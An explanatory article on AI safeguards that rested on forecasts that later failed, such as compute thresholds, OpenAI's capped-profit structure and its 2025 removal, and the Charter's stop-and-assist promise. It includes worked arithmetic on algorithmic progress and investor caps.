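# AI safeguards built on forecasts that proved wrong

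## What it means for a safeguard to rest on a forecast

A safeguard on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule, contract term, company structure or public promise meant to keep AI development safe or to share its gains. Governments have put some safeguards into law, and AI companies have imposed others on themselves. OpenAI's capped-profit company limited what investors could earn. Some American laws place duties on developers who use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and Anthropic promised to pause if its protections fell behind its models' abilities. The designers of these measures could not know how the technology would develop, so they had to make assumptions about what it would cost, how soon it would come and who else would be building it.

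An assumption of that sort is a premise if the safeguard works as designed only when the assumption is true. Some premises are written forecasts, while others are things nobody thought to write down. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of how law copes with new technology, gives the example of traffic rules, which limit speed because cars can go fast but include no altitude limits because cars cannot fly. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a guide to a planning method that began in the US military, calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success rests heavily on it and "vulnerable" if events could overturn it. Someone planning dinner on a restaurant patio assumes that the sun will set as usual and that the evening will be warm, but only the second assumption is worth worrying about.

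### Terms the cases depend on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more vaguely as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The difference matters for any promise that takes effect at AGI, because an economist could at least try to check the Charter's definition against actual jobs, while "generally smarter" offers little to check.

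A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the models that count as frontier change every few months. Some laws give the term a fixed definition, and regulators also use related terms such as "dual-use foundation model".

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled rather than the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 such chips a year, and rather more in practice, since chips seldom run at their top speed.

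There is no standard way of counting training compute. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and leave out the later stages that turn it into a useful assistant. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually took only about 1 percent as many operations when they wrote. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so the omitted operations may matter out of proportion to their number. The count also omits inference compute, the computing power that a finished model uses, for instance when it reasons at length before answering.

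Regulators like training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and a high threshold exempts small laboratories, which could never afford to reach it. Compute also partly tracks a model's ability. As compute grows, the model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls smoothly, and its practical abilities improve too, but with occasional jumps.

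Algorithmic progress weakens this link over time, as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, OpenAI's GPT-5 beats its earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI likely used less compute to train GPT-5.

How fast this happens is surprisingly hard to pin down. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and then fitted the relation

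C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the capability that extra compute buys, and b the quality of the methods. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models. That gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which means that each year the same capability needed about a sixth of the compute. The three families disagreed so much about k, however, that the range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) sets a figure of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025 against an older estimate of 3.

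If a capability takes F operations today and the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, it will take F/g^t operations after t years. Something that now takes 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about 25 months at a rate of 3, 15 months at a rate of 6, and 7 months at a rate of 60. A yearly rate may even be the wrong way to describe this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on how much compute a developer uses. If so, a small developer cannot get most of the gain just by waiting.

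### Five kinds of premise

The premises behind AI safeguards concern cost and capital, the timing of a technology, the number of competitors, the conduct of governments and rivals, and what can be measured.

Premises about cost and capital concern how much money advanced AI will need and on what terms investors will supply it. These premises become outdated quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a budget that ignored the growth would be 25 times too small after two years if chip prices stayed the same.

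The most familiar forecasts are about timing, meaning when a milestone will arrive or how much warning there will be. Even a steady trend can be a poor guide to these. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had scheduled protections by extrapolating from the first four years would have been late within months.

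A promise to help, join or give way to whoever is in the lead assumes that the leader can be identified, so the number of competitors matters. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues placed the ten best models within about 0.2 points of one another, on a scale where the frontier advanced by 0.55 points a year, which means that less than five months of progress separated first from tenth.

A company that binds itself may also be counting on what others will do. It may expect rivals to make the same promise, or a government to turn the promise into law before keeping it alone becomes too hard. A legislature that leaves a requirement out of a bill because companies already meet it voluntarily is also counting on those companies to continue.

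Finally, a safeguard needs something to measure. A compute threshold depends on training compute tracking danger, and a promise tied to a dangerous capability depends on testers being able to tell when a model has it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is favourable to the idea but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, including that loss describes a model after pre-training. It does not capture the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a laboratory could stay under a limit on loss alone while its finished models became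 more capable. Testing the finished models directly is also difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

A safeguard can rest on several premises at once. For example, a compute threshold that spares small firms depends on premises about both cost and measurement.

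### Four ways of failing

When the forecast behind a safeguard proves wrong, the safeguard may become so restrictive that someone removes it. Suppose a ferry company promises its town never to borrow more than $2 million, the price of one boat, because its directors expect one boat to be enough. The town then triples in size. The directors can't both keep the promise and run a usable ferry service, so they drop the limit. Companies' promises about their own conduct seem especially likely to be dropped this way, because the company restricted by the limit also has the power to remove it.

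A safeguard can also remain in force but no longer cover the danger it was written for. Suppose a city requires a licence for drones heavier than 25 kilograms, since only a heavy drone can carry a dangerous load. A few years later, a 5-kilogram drone can carry the same load, and nobody needs a licence to fly one. Bennett Moses gives a real example. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tapes. Copying then moved to the internet, which the Act did not cover. Algorithmic progress could make compute thresholds ineffective in the same way. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, lawmakers have to lower the threshold, and that if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough, no threshold would help.

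A safeguard can also catch the wrong targets. Suppose a town bans lorries over ten tonnes from its centre to keep the nights quiet. The heavy lorries then go electric and become nearly silent, while delivery motorbikes, which the ban doesn't cover, keep everybody awake. Some mismatch between a rule and its purpose is normal, and lawmakers accept it knowingly because a rule with a plain number in it is easy to follow and enforce. According to Bennett Moses, technological change is distinctive because it adds mismatch that nobody chose and upsets a balance the rule-maker struck on purpose. Heim and Koessler warn that a low compute threshold may cover harmless models and a high one may miss risky ones, and they do not think it obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall over time.

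The last way such a safeguard can fail is that its trigger never clearly fires. A research station might promise to evacuate "when the volcano begins to erupt", with its staff expecting one unmistakable blast. If they instead get two years of steam, tremors and light ash, and every geologist dates the start of the eruption differently, they may never leave, even though nobody has broken the promise. Legal terms that once seemed clear can become ambiguous in a similar way. Until in vitro fertilisation, as Bennett Moses notes, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother (adoption aside), and a rule giving custody to "the mother" was clear. Afterwards, the word could mean two people. The original drafters could not have prevented this without foreseeing the technology.

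### How to tell that a forecast was to blame

Many safeguards change for reasons unrelated to a forecast. President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the first compute threshold to take effect, and President Trump revoked the order, along with many others, when he took office. He would probably have done so regardless of how well the threshold had held up.

Each case must meet three conditions: a statement made at the time shows that the designers held the expectation, they would have designed the safeguard differently without it, and the safeguard's later change can be traced to the expectation proving wrong. A change in effect counts even if the text was never amended, as when a threshold no longer catches anything.

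The ferry company would pass if the minutes of its first meeting recorded a director saying that one boat would be enough, if the debt limit matched the price of one boat, and if the board dropped the limit in the week it ordered a second boat. If new owners who disliked all debt limits had dropped the limit instead, the forecast would still have been wrong, but it would not explain why they dropped it.

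The requirement for a statement from the time is hard to meet, because statements of expectation are much harder to find than statements of purpose. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, for example, presents the cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. This explains why OpenAI wanted a cap, but not how much money it expected to need. Premises that nobody wrote down, which Dewar considers the dangerous ones, will tend to fail this part of the test. Sometimes a premise can be inferred from the design, for example from an oddly specific number, but a finding that rests on the design alone is weaker and should be described as weaker.

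A forecast that failed may have been sensible when it was made, but hindsight makes this harder to judge, which is why old documents are needed. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 people short scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as a hurricane that grows stronger or weaker after scientists treat it with a chemical. People who did not know the result gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 50 percent. People who knew the result but were told to answer as if they did not gave it 59 percent, even though the experimenters had explained the bias to them beforehand. When the same people saw the scenario again without the result, their average fell to 49 percent. This suggests that people who have learned an outcome can still judge fairly if the question leaves it out, though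 the experiment was small and most participants were young.

People's memory of what they expected is less reliable than a written record. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their expectations as closer to what then happened than they had been, though they did not come to see the outcome as more foreseeable or more inevitable. Salmen and colleagues found that, two weeks after their main experiment, people's answers followed the last answer they had given, whether or not it had been biased. Applying this finding from students to company boards is a stretch, but an executive who has explained a decision in public several times may well come to believe the explanation.

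A party's own account of why it changed a rule is evidence, but not proof. Although insiders know what they discussed, they also have reason to say that circumstances changed even if they wanted more money. It helps to check whether the new rule fits the stated reason. Suppose a ferry company's directors say they relaxed its debt limit because the town turned out to need three boats. We would expect the new limit to be about the price of three boats. If they abolished the limit, the cost of boats was probably not their only reason.

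## OpenAI's capped-profit company

OpenAI has rebuilt its legal structure twice since its founding in 2015, both times because, it said, advanced AI would cost far more than it had expected. It capped investors' profits in 2019 and removed the cap in 2025, just over two years after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that the cap helped keep OpenAI focused on its mission.

### From donations to capped returns

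OpenAI started as a nonprofit research laboratory. In December 2024, when it explained why it wanted a new structure, it recalled that its founders had expected progress to come from the ideas of top researchers and had thought that "supercomputing clusters were less important" (OpenAI, 2024). A laboratory of that kind could hope to fund itself with donations. It had no products or revenue, and it collected $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, along with computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023), but by OpenAI's account only about $130 million of that arrived, so some of the shortage came from unmet pledges rather than the price of computing.

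In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI 2019). TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote the same day that nobody could stay at the cutting edge of AI research without a massive increase in spending on computing. Donors were not going to supply billions, so OpenAI set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board.

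Investors and employees of OpenAI LP could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. They also signed papers accepting that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. According to The Economist, the company could reinvest all its profits until it built AGI, so investors might wait many years for a payment. In the recorded talk *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (Stanford eCorner, 2023), Sutskever explained that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid investors and employees what it owed them. An investment in OpenAI LP was therefore a bit like a very generous loan, whereas an ordinary share has no limit on its returns and never expires.

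### How the cap worked

OpenAI capped investors' returns at a multiple of the money they put in. For the first round of investors, including Khosla Ventures and the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the multiple was 100, so a stake of $10 million could pay at most $1 billion. TechCrunch, which gave that example at the time, reported that some people thought profits on this scale were "limited" in name only, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have been enough. OpenAI justified the figure by citing the risks those investors were taking, and expected later investors to get lower multiples as the company made progress.

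OpenAI negotiated the cap multiple with each investor, so there was never a single cap for everyone. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 but was not part of the round that capped returns at 100 times the investment, as Fortune (2019) reported. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently referring to new investments. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, records the remark.

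The arithmetic is simple. If one investor puts in I₁ dollars at a multiple of m₁, another puts in I₂ at m₂, and so on, the most that all of them together can receive is

C = m₁I₁ + m₂I₂ + …

and the nonprofit gets whatever the company pays out beyond C. (This assumes that the company pays every investor in full before the nonprofit gets anything, which simplifies the real order of payment.) Suppose OpenAI raises $10 billion at a multiple of 10. Then $100 billion stands ahead of the nonprofit. If it raises $500 billion at the same multiple, $5 trillion stands ahead of the nonprofit, which is four times the valuation OpenAI was asking of investors in late 2026.

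So a cap written as a multiple weakens as the company needs more capital, even if the multiple stays the same. Lowering the multiple would not have helped much. To raise $500 billion and keep C at $100 billion, OpenAI would have had to offer a multiple of 0.2, guaranteeing that investors would lose at least 80 percent of their money.

The cap could deliver most of the gains to the nonprofit only if OpenAI raised little money relative to the value it created. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it expected this, and that if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees.

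The cap may also have been due to rise. The Economist reported in November 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-times limit by 20 percent a year from 2025. The forum post traces the claim to The Economist and to The Information, a technology news site, and notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged it, so it is plausible but unconfirmed. The effect would have been large. If the increases compound, a cap of 100 becomes 100 × 1.2ⁿ after n increases, which is 120 after one, 249 after five, 619 after ten and 3,834 after twenty. The $10 million stake could then have paid up to $6.2 billion after ten increases and $38 billion after twenty. (If each increase were 20 percent of the original figure, the cap would reach only 300 after ten.)

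With compounding, a stake that was still under its cap in 2025 and then grew by less than 20 percent a year would never reach the cap, and the nonprofit would receive none of that investor's gains. The rule had almost no time to operate, since OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025. But if the reports are right, OpenAI had arranged to loosen the cap at least a year before it publicly said its structure was an obstacle to raising money.

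### The $10 billion estimate

OpenAI said in its December 2024 statement that in 2019 it had estimated it would have to raise "on the order of $10B to build AGI". It published this recollection while arguing for a change, but its 2019 announcement does include the phrase "billions of dollars". That phrase is consistent with an estimate of $10 billion and would be a strange way to describe hundreds of billions.

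The estimate turned out to be far too low. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that "we once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined". In May 2025 Altman told employees in a letter that the company's services required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions (OpenAI, 2025). That October OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, 25 times the 2019 estimate (Fortune, 2025). The company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, according to OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* puts the company's spending commitments at roughly 100 times its 2025 revenue.

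However, these numbers do not all measure the same thing. The $10 billion was for building AGI. In 2019 OpenAI planned to work only on research and hoped to figure out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". OpenAI says that by 2020 it had to show investors that the technology could earn money sooner, so it built a product. ChatGPT followed in 2022 and had over 300 million weekly users by the end of 2024. When Altman wrote of hundreds of billions, he meant the cost of both training models and serving everyone who wanted to use them. The gap between the two figures therefore reflects both a change in what OpenAI was trying to do and a mistake about what AGI would cost.

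A cost forecast shaped the cap. OpenAI created the for-profit company because it needed billions of dollars. It did not expect to need hundreds of billions, so it could describe a 100-times return as a modest share of the total.

### One dominant company or many

In his letter of May 2025, Altman gave a different reason for dropping the cap. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This premise about the number of competitors is separate from the premise about capital, since the cost of building AGI does not determine how many companies build it.

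Evidence from the time suggests that Altman did think this way. He said in 2020 that if OpenAI built AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone starting from here could ever reach, and that it would not be okay for one group of investors to own that. This worry makes sense only if one company wins. OpenAI's founders had also started with a single competitor in mind. In 2015 Google's DeepMind was the leading AI company and the only major one explicitly trying to build AGI, and Altman wrote that year that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to get there first. Still, OpenAI had not ruled out having many competitors. In its 2019 announcement, it mentioned a possible competitive race and offered to merge with another organization to avoid one.

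Competition alone is an odd reason to remove the profit cap. If many companies share the market, each is less likely to make the enormous profits that the cap is meant to catch, so the cap would seldom take anything from investors and they would have little reason to mind it. Competition becomes a reason to remove the cap once capital is scarce, because investors who can buy ordinary shares in a rival will want a discount on capped ones or will refuse them. Altman pointed out in his letter that its rivals Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations. A company might have raised $10 billion from patient investors willing to accept a cap, but raising hundreds of billions meant dealing with nearly everybody who had money to invest.

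By 2025 the cap had also started to matter in practice. *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring* (Oreskovic, 2025) noted that OpenAI was a $300 billion company in May of that year. Anyone who had invested at a valuation of $3 billion or less would by then have made 100 times their money on paper, leaving aside dilution from later funding. Any further returns on their stake would have gone to the nonprofit, as OpenAI had intended in 2019. Early investors therefore stood to gain a great deal from the cap's removal, whether or not the forecast was right.

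### The attempt to end the nonprofit's control

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have changed much more than the profit cap. The company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, because investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own some of its shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

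By then OpenAI was raising money on terms that penalized it for keeping the old structure. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 reportedly gained the right to ask for it back if the company did not convert within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a $40 billion round in March 2025, announced that the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Large investors clearly disliked the cap, which supports OpenAI's account. But OpenAI had agreed to these terms, so it was partly responsible for the deadlines it faced in 2025.

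The need for capital explains the removal of the cap better than it explains the attempt to end the nonprofit's control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, who returned within days. Investors balked at nonprofit control after that, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. They had learned that a board with no duty to them could dismiss the chief executive without warning. That would presumably have bothered them just as much if OpenAI had needed only $10 billion.

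Former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of more than 50 Californian organizations objected. The fullest statement of their case is *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI holds its charitable assets, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both can enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. The letter's central argument is that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to do that. If so, a shortage of money for building AGI doesn't by itself justify weakening the safeguards. Under its Charter, OpenAI also considers its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve it.

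OpenAI's supporters can point to another line in the Charter, which says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any real effect on how AGI turns out. Much of the dispute depends on whether that is true. If OpenAI can do little for the public once it falls behind its rivals, then it can hardly carry out its mission without capital. But if it could still do a lot of good from second or fifth place, then it gave up its safeguards to compete for a lead that its mission did not require.

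*Not for Private Gain* also argues that no sum of money could be worth as much to the nonprofit as control over a leading AI company. Attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, but in a public benefit corporation only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would usually want more profit. The letter cites reports that investors had made recent funding conditional on removing the profit cap, and warns of a "massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders. It asks why the arrangements Altman praised to Congress in 2023 became obstacles in 2024.

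OpenAI's 2019 pledge to its mission "regardless of how the world evolves" is weaker evidence that it meant to bind itself than the critics suggest. They quote the pledge without the preceding sentence, in which OpenAI said that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". OpenAI had promised to keep its mission but had made no such promise about the cap.

OpenAI argued publicly that a more valuable company would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced charities in history, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people paying for the mission. It also answered its critics in a letter to California's attorney general, which the Obsolete article describes as full of "surprising admissions, denials, and attacks".

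On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept its plan to remove the profit cap. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, attributed the decision on control to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general.

### What the nonprofit received and what it lost

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025 through a recapitalization, which exchanged the old claims on the company for new ones. Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection", and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

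| | Company of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Company since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The new corporation's board | The nonprofit, which appoints and can replace every director |
| What investors can earn | A negotiated multiple of their money | No limit | No limit |
| What the nonprofit gets | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a value set by independent advisers | 26 percent of the shares, plus a warrant |

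The attorneys general mainly secured the nonprofit's continued control of the company. Taylor (2025) says in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made "several changes" as a result of nearly a year of talks with them. Under Delaware's terms, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, also keeps the committee that oversees safety across the company. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

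This separation is slight. All the other Foundation directors also joined the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, although a second was to step back to observer status within a year. When the Foundation supervises the company, its directors are therefore mostly supervising themselves. However, all eleven Foundation directors except Altman are independent.

The Foundation's 26 percent was worth about $130 billion at the time, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation first committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Under the old structure it might have received no money until after AGI, so getting money early is a real gain.

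Whether the Foundation ended up richer or poorer in the long run depends on how much capital OpenAI would have raised under the caps. If the company is eventually worth V and investors could claim at most C, the old structure would have given the nonprofit V − C, or nothing if V is below C. The new one gives it 0.26V, before the warrant and before any dilution. The old structure is better for the nonprofit when

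V − C > 0.26V, or V > 1.35C

At a company value of $1.25 trillion, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake is worth $325 billion. If OpenAI had raised $10 billion at a multiple of 10, the nonprofit would have had $1.15 trillion under the cap, more than three times as much. But if OpenAI had raised $500 billion at the same multiple, the nonprofit would have had nothing at that value, and it would have had more under the cap than from its shares only once the company was worth more than about $6.8 trillion.

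This is an illustration, since OpenAI has not published each investor's cap, but it complicates the critics' claim that removing the cap took wealth from the public. The claim would be right if OpenAI's 2019 estimate of its capital needs had held. With capital needs in the hundreds of billions of dollars, the caps might have left the nonprofit with less than its shares do, unless the company became extremely valuable.

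Altman's worry in 2020, though, was about what would happen if OpenAI became spectacularly valuable, and in that case the Foundation is clearly worse off than before. The cap would have sent nearly all of an almost unlimited fortune to the nonprofit, whereas about three quarters would now go to other shareholders. The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, makes up for some of this. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price is above that mark, the more shares the Foundation gets. A tenfold rise over 15 years is an average of about 16.6 percent a year, and from a starting value of $500 billion it would make the existing shares worth $5 trillion. OpenAI says that the Foundation would then receive "significant additional equity" but does not say how much, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the warrant matches the old cap.

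The recapitalization also changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI, which belong with the company's other promises about AGI.

### Since the recapitalization

In May 2026, a jury rejected the most direct legal challenge to OpenAI's conversion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the company and Altman for $150 billion over its move away from its original nonprofit form. The 2025 structure remains in place.

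Once OpenAI could sell ordinary shares, it at first raised far more money than seemed possible in 2019. A round in March 2026 drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), twelve times the old estimate of the total cost of building AGI. Investors in that round accepted nonprofit control of the company, which suggests that the December 2024 plan to remove this control was not necessary for raising capital. The round does not show whether they would also have accepted the profit cap, because OpenAI had already removed it.

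In June OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. It was worth $852 billion at the time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Altman then ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company first had a lot to do on safety and alignment and on working with governments. By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

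OpenAI has meanwhile found it harder to raise private money. In September it set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to Rao's *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (2026). When demand fell short, the company cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that the company had secured about $11 billion by early November, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading. The round was still incomplete on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

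OpenAI had already removed the cap, so it could not explain why some investors hesitated. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), summarizing the Financial Times, attributes their reluctance to OpenAI's valuation and the amount of cash it consumes. Anthropic, whose shares were also uncapped, had raised more than $100 billion in its stock market listing in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion rather than the $2 trillion people had first expected.

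## OpenAI commitments that take effect when AGI is near

Two OpenAI commitments depended on people being able to tell when AGI was close or had arrived. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that got close to AGI first. Its 2019 contract with Microsoft licensed OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI. OpenAI never publicly invoked either commitment. In April 2026 it left the Charter's promise out of a new statement of principles, and the next day it announced contract terms under which reaching AGI no longer seems to matter.

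### The promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

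OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival that is ahead makes most sense when two laboratories are close to AGI. Each may skip safety tests because a month of testing could lose it the race. If the one behind gives up and lends the leader its staff and computers, the leader has time to run the tests. In 2023 OpenAI still cited the promise, alongside the profit cap, as part of a structure meant to give it the right incentives.

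The promise binds OpenAI only if another project is ahead of it, OpenAI accepts that the project shares its values, and someone is willing to estimate the probability that the project will succeed. These conditions are harder to meet when several companies are nearly tied.

The two-year example could refer to a project's chance of reaching AGI before anyone else. If n equally strong companies are racing, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds within two years is A, then each has a chance of A/n of being first. With five companies and A at 90 percent, that is 18 percent. Even with only two companies, A/n cannot exceed one half, so the commitment would not take effect even if AGI were almost certain to arrive.

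The example could also refer to a project's chance of succeeding at all, whether or not others do. In that case, companies at nearly the same level would all pass a 50% chance at about the same time. In Ho and colleagues' ranking, the tenth best model in late 2025 was less than five months of progress behind the best. A company five months behind would reach roughly the leader's odds five months later, so OpenAI would have to stop competing when it was about to pass 50% itself.

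Other signs don't point to an obvious leader either. Anthropic's valuation reached $800 billion in April 2026, on a par with OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026). *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reported that the two companies launched a series of cheaper models within weeks of each other that September.

OpenAI would also have to judge its rival's values, and it would have an obvious reason to find fault. Altman's 2015 remark about Google suggests that DeepMind might not have passed. Anthropic looks like a better candidate, since former OpenAI staff run it and it also presents itself as safety-minded. But two companies can both care about safety and still disagree about something as large as military access to their AI. Desmarais reports that Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered military access in February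 2026, and that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War at the end of that month.

OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's chances without seeing its unreleased models, and the competitor might exaggerate its progress to investors or play it down to regulators. Companies say more about their own progress, but not always precisely. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI executives said they were 80 percent of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year. Being 80 percent of the way to AGI does not mean having an 80 percent chance of reaching it within two years. The promise also requires nothing of OpenAI when OpenAI itself is the company close to AGI.

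If OpenAI did stop, the leader would be under nearly as much pressure as before, with four other companies still racing. The promise would still have some value, because OpenAI's computing capacity might widen the leader's lead enough to allow some time for safety work. But it could end the race only if OpenAI and the leader were the only serious competitors, or if the others stopped too.

### The principles of April 2026

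On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, a new statement by its chief executive (Altman, 2026). It lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and does not repeat the promise to stop and assist. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

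The 2026 statement suits a crowded field better, because companies could pause together without first agreeing on who is ahead. It is also much weaker than the 2018 commitment, because it describes something OpenAI expected to happen and has no trigger, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken its word.

Desmarais concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a rival. That is probably right in practice, but OpenAI did not announce that the new principles replace the Charter. The Charter was still on its website in late June, including the promise to step aside. Earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that the five principles guide its work. In the April statement, Altman pledged to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not explain there why the promise was left out.

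A failed forecast may not be the only reason. Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Anyone who believes this has reason to dislike the 2018 promise even if a clear leader emerges, because OpenAI would be making the strongest project stronger.

### Who could declare AGI under the Microsoft contract

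When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft could make money from pre-AGI technology but had no right to AGI itself, which fits the reasoning behind OpenAI's profit cap.

Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board determined that AGI had arrived. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter, as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

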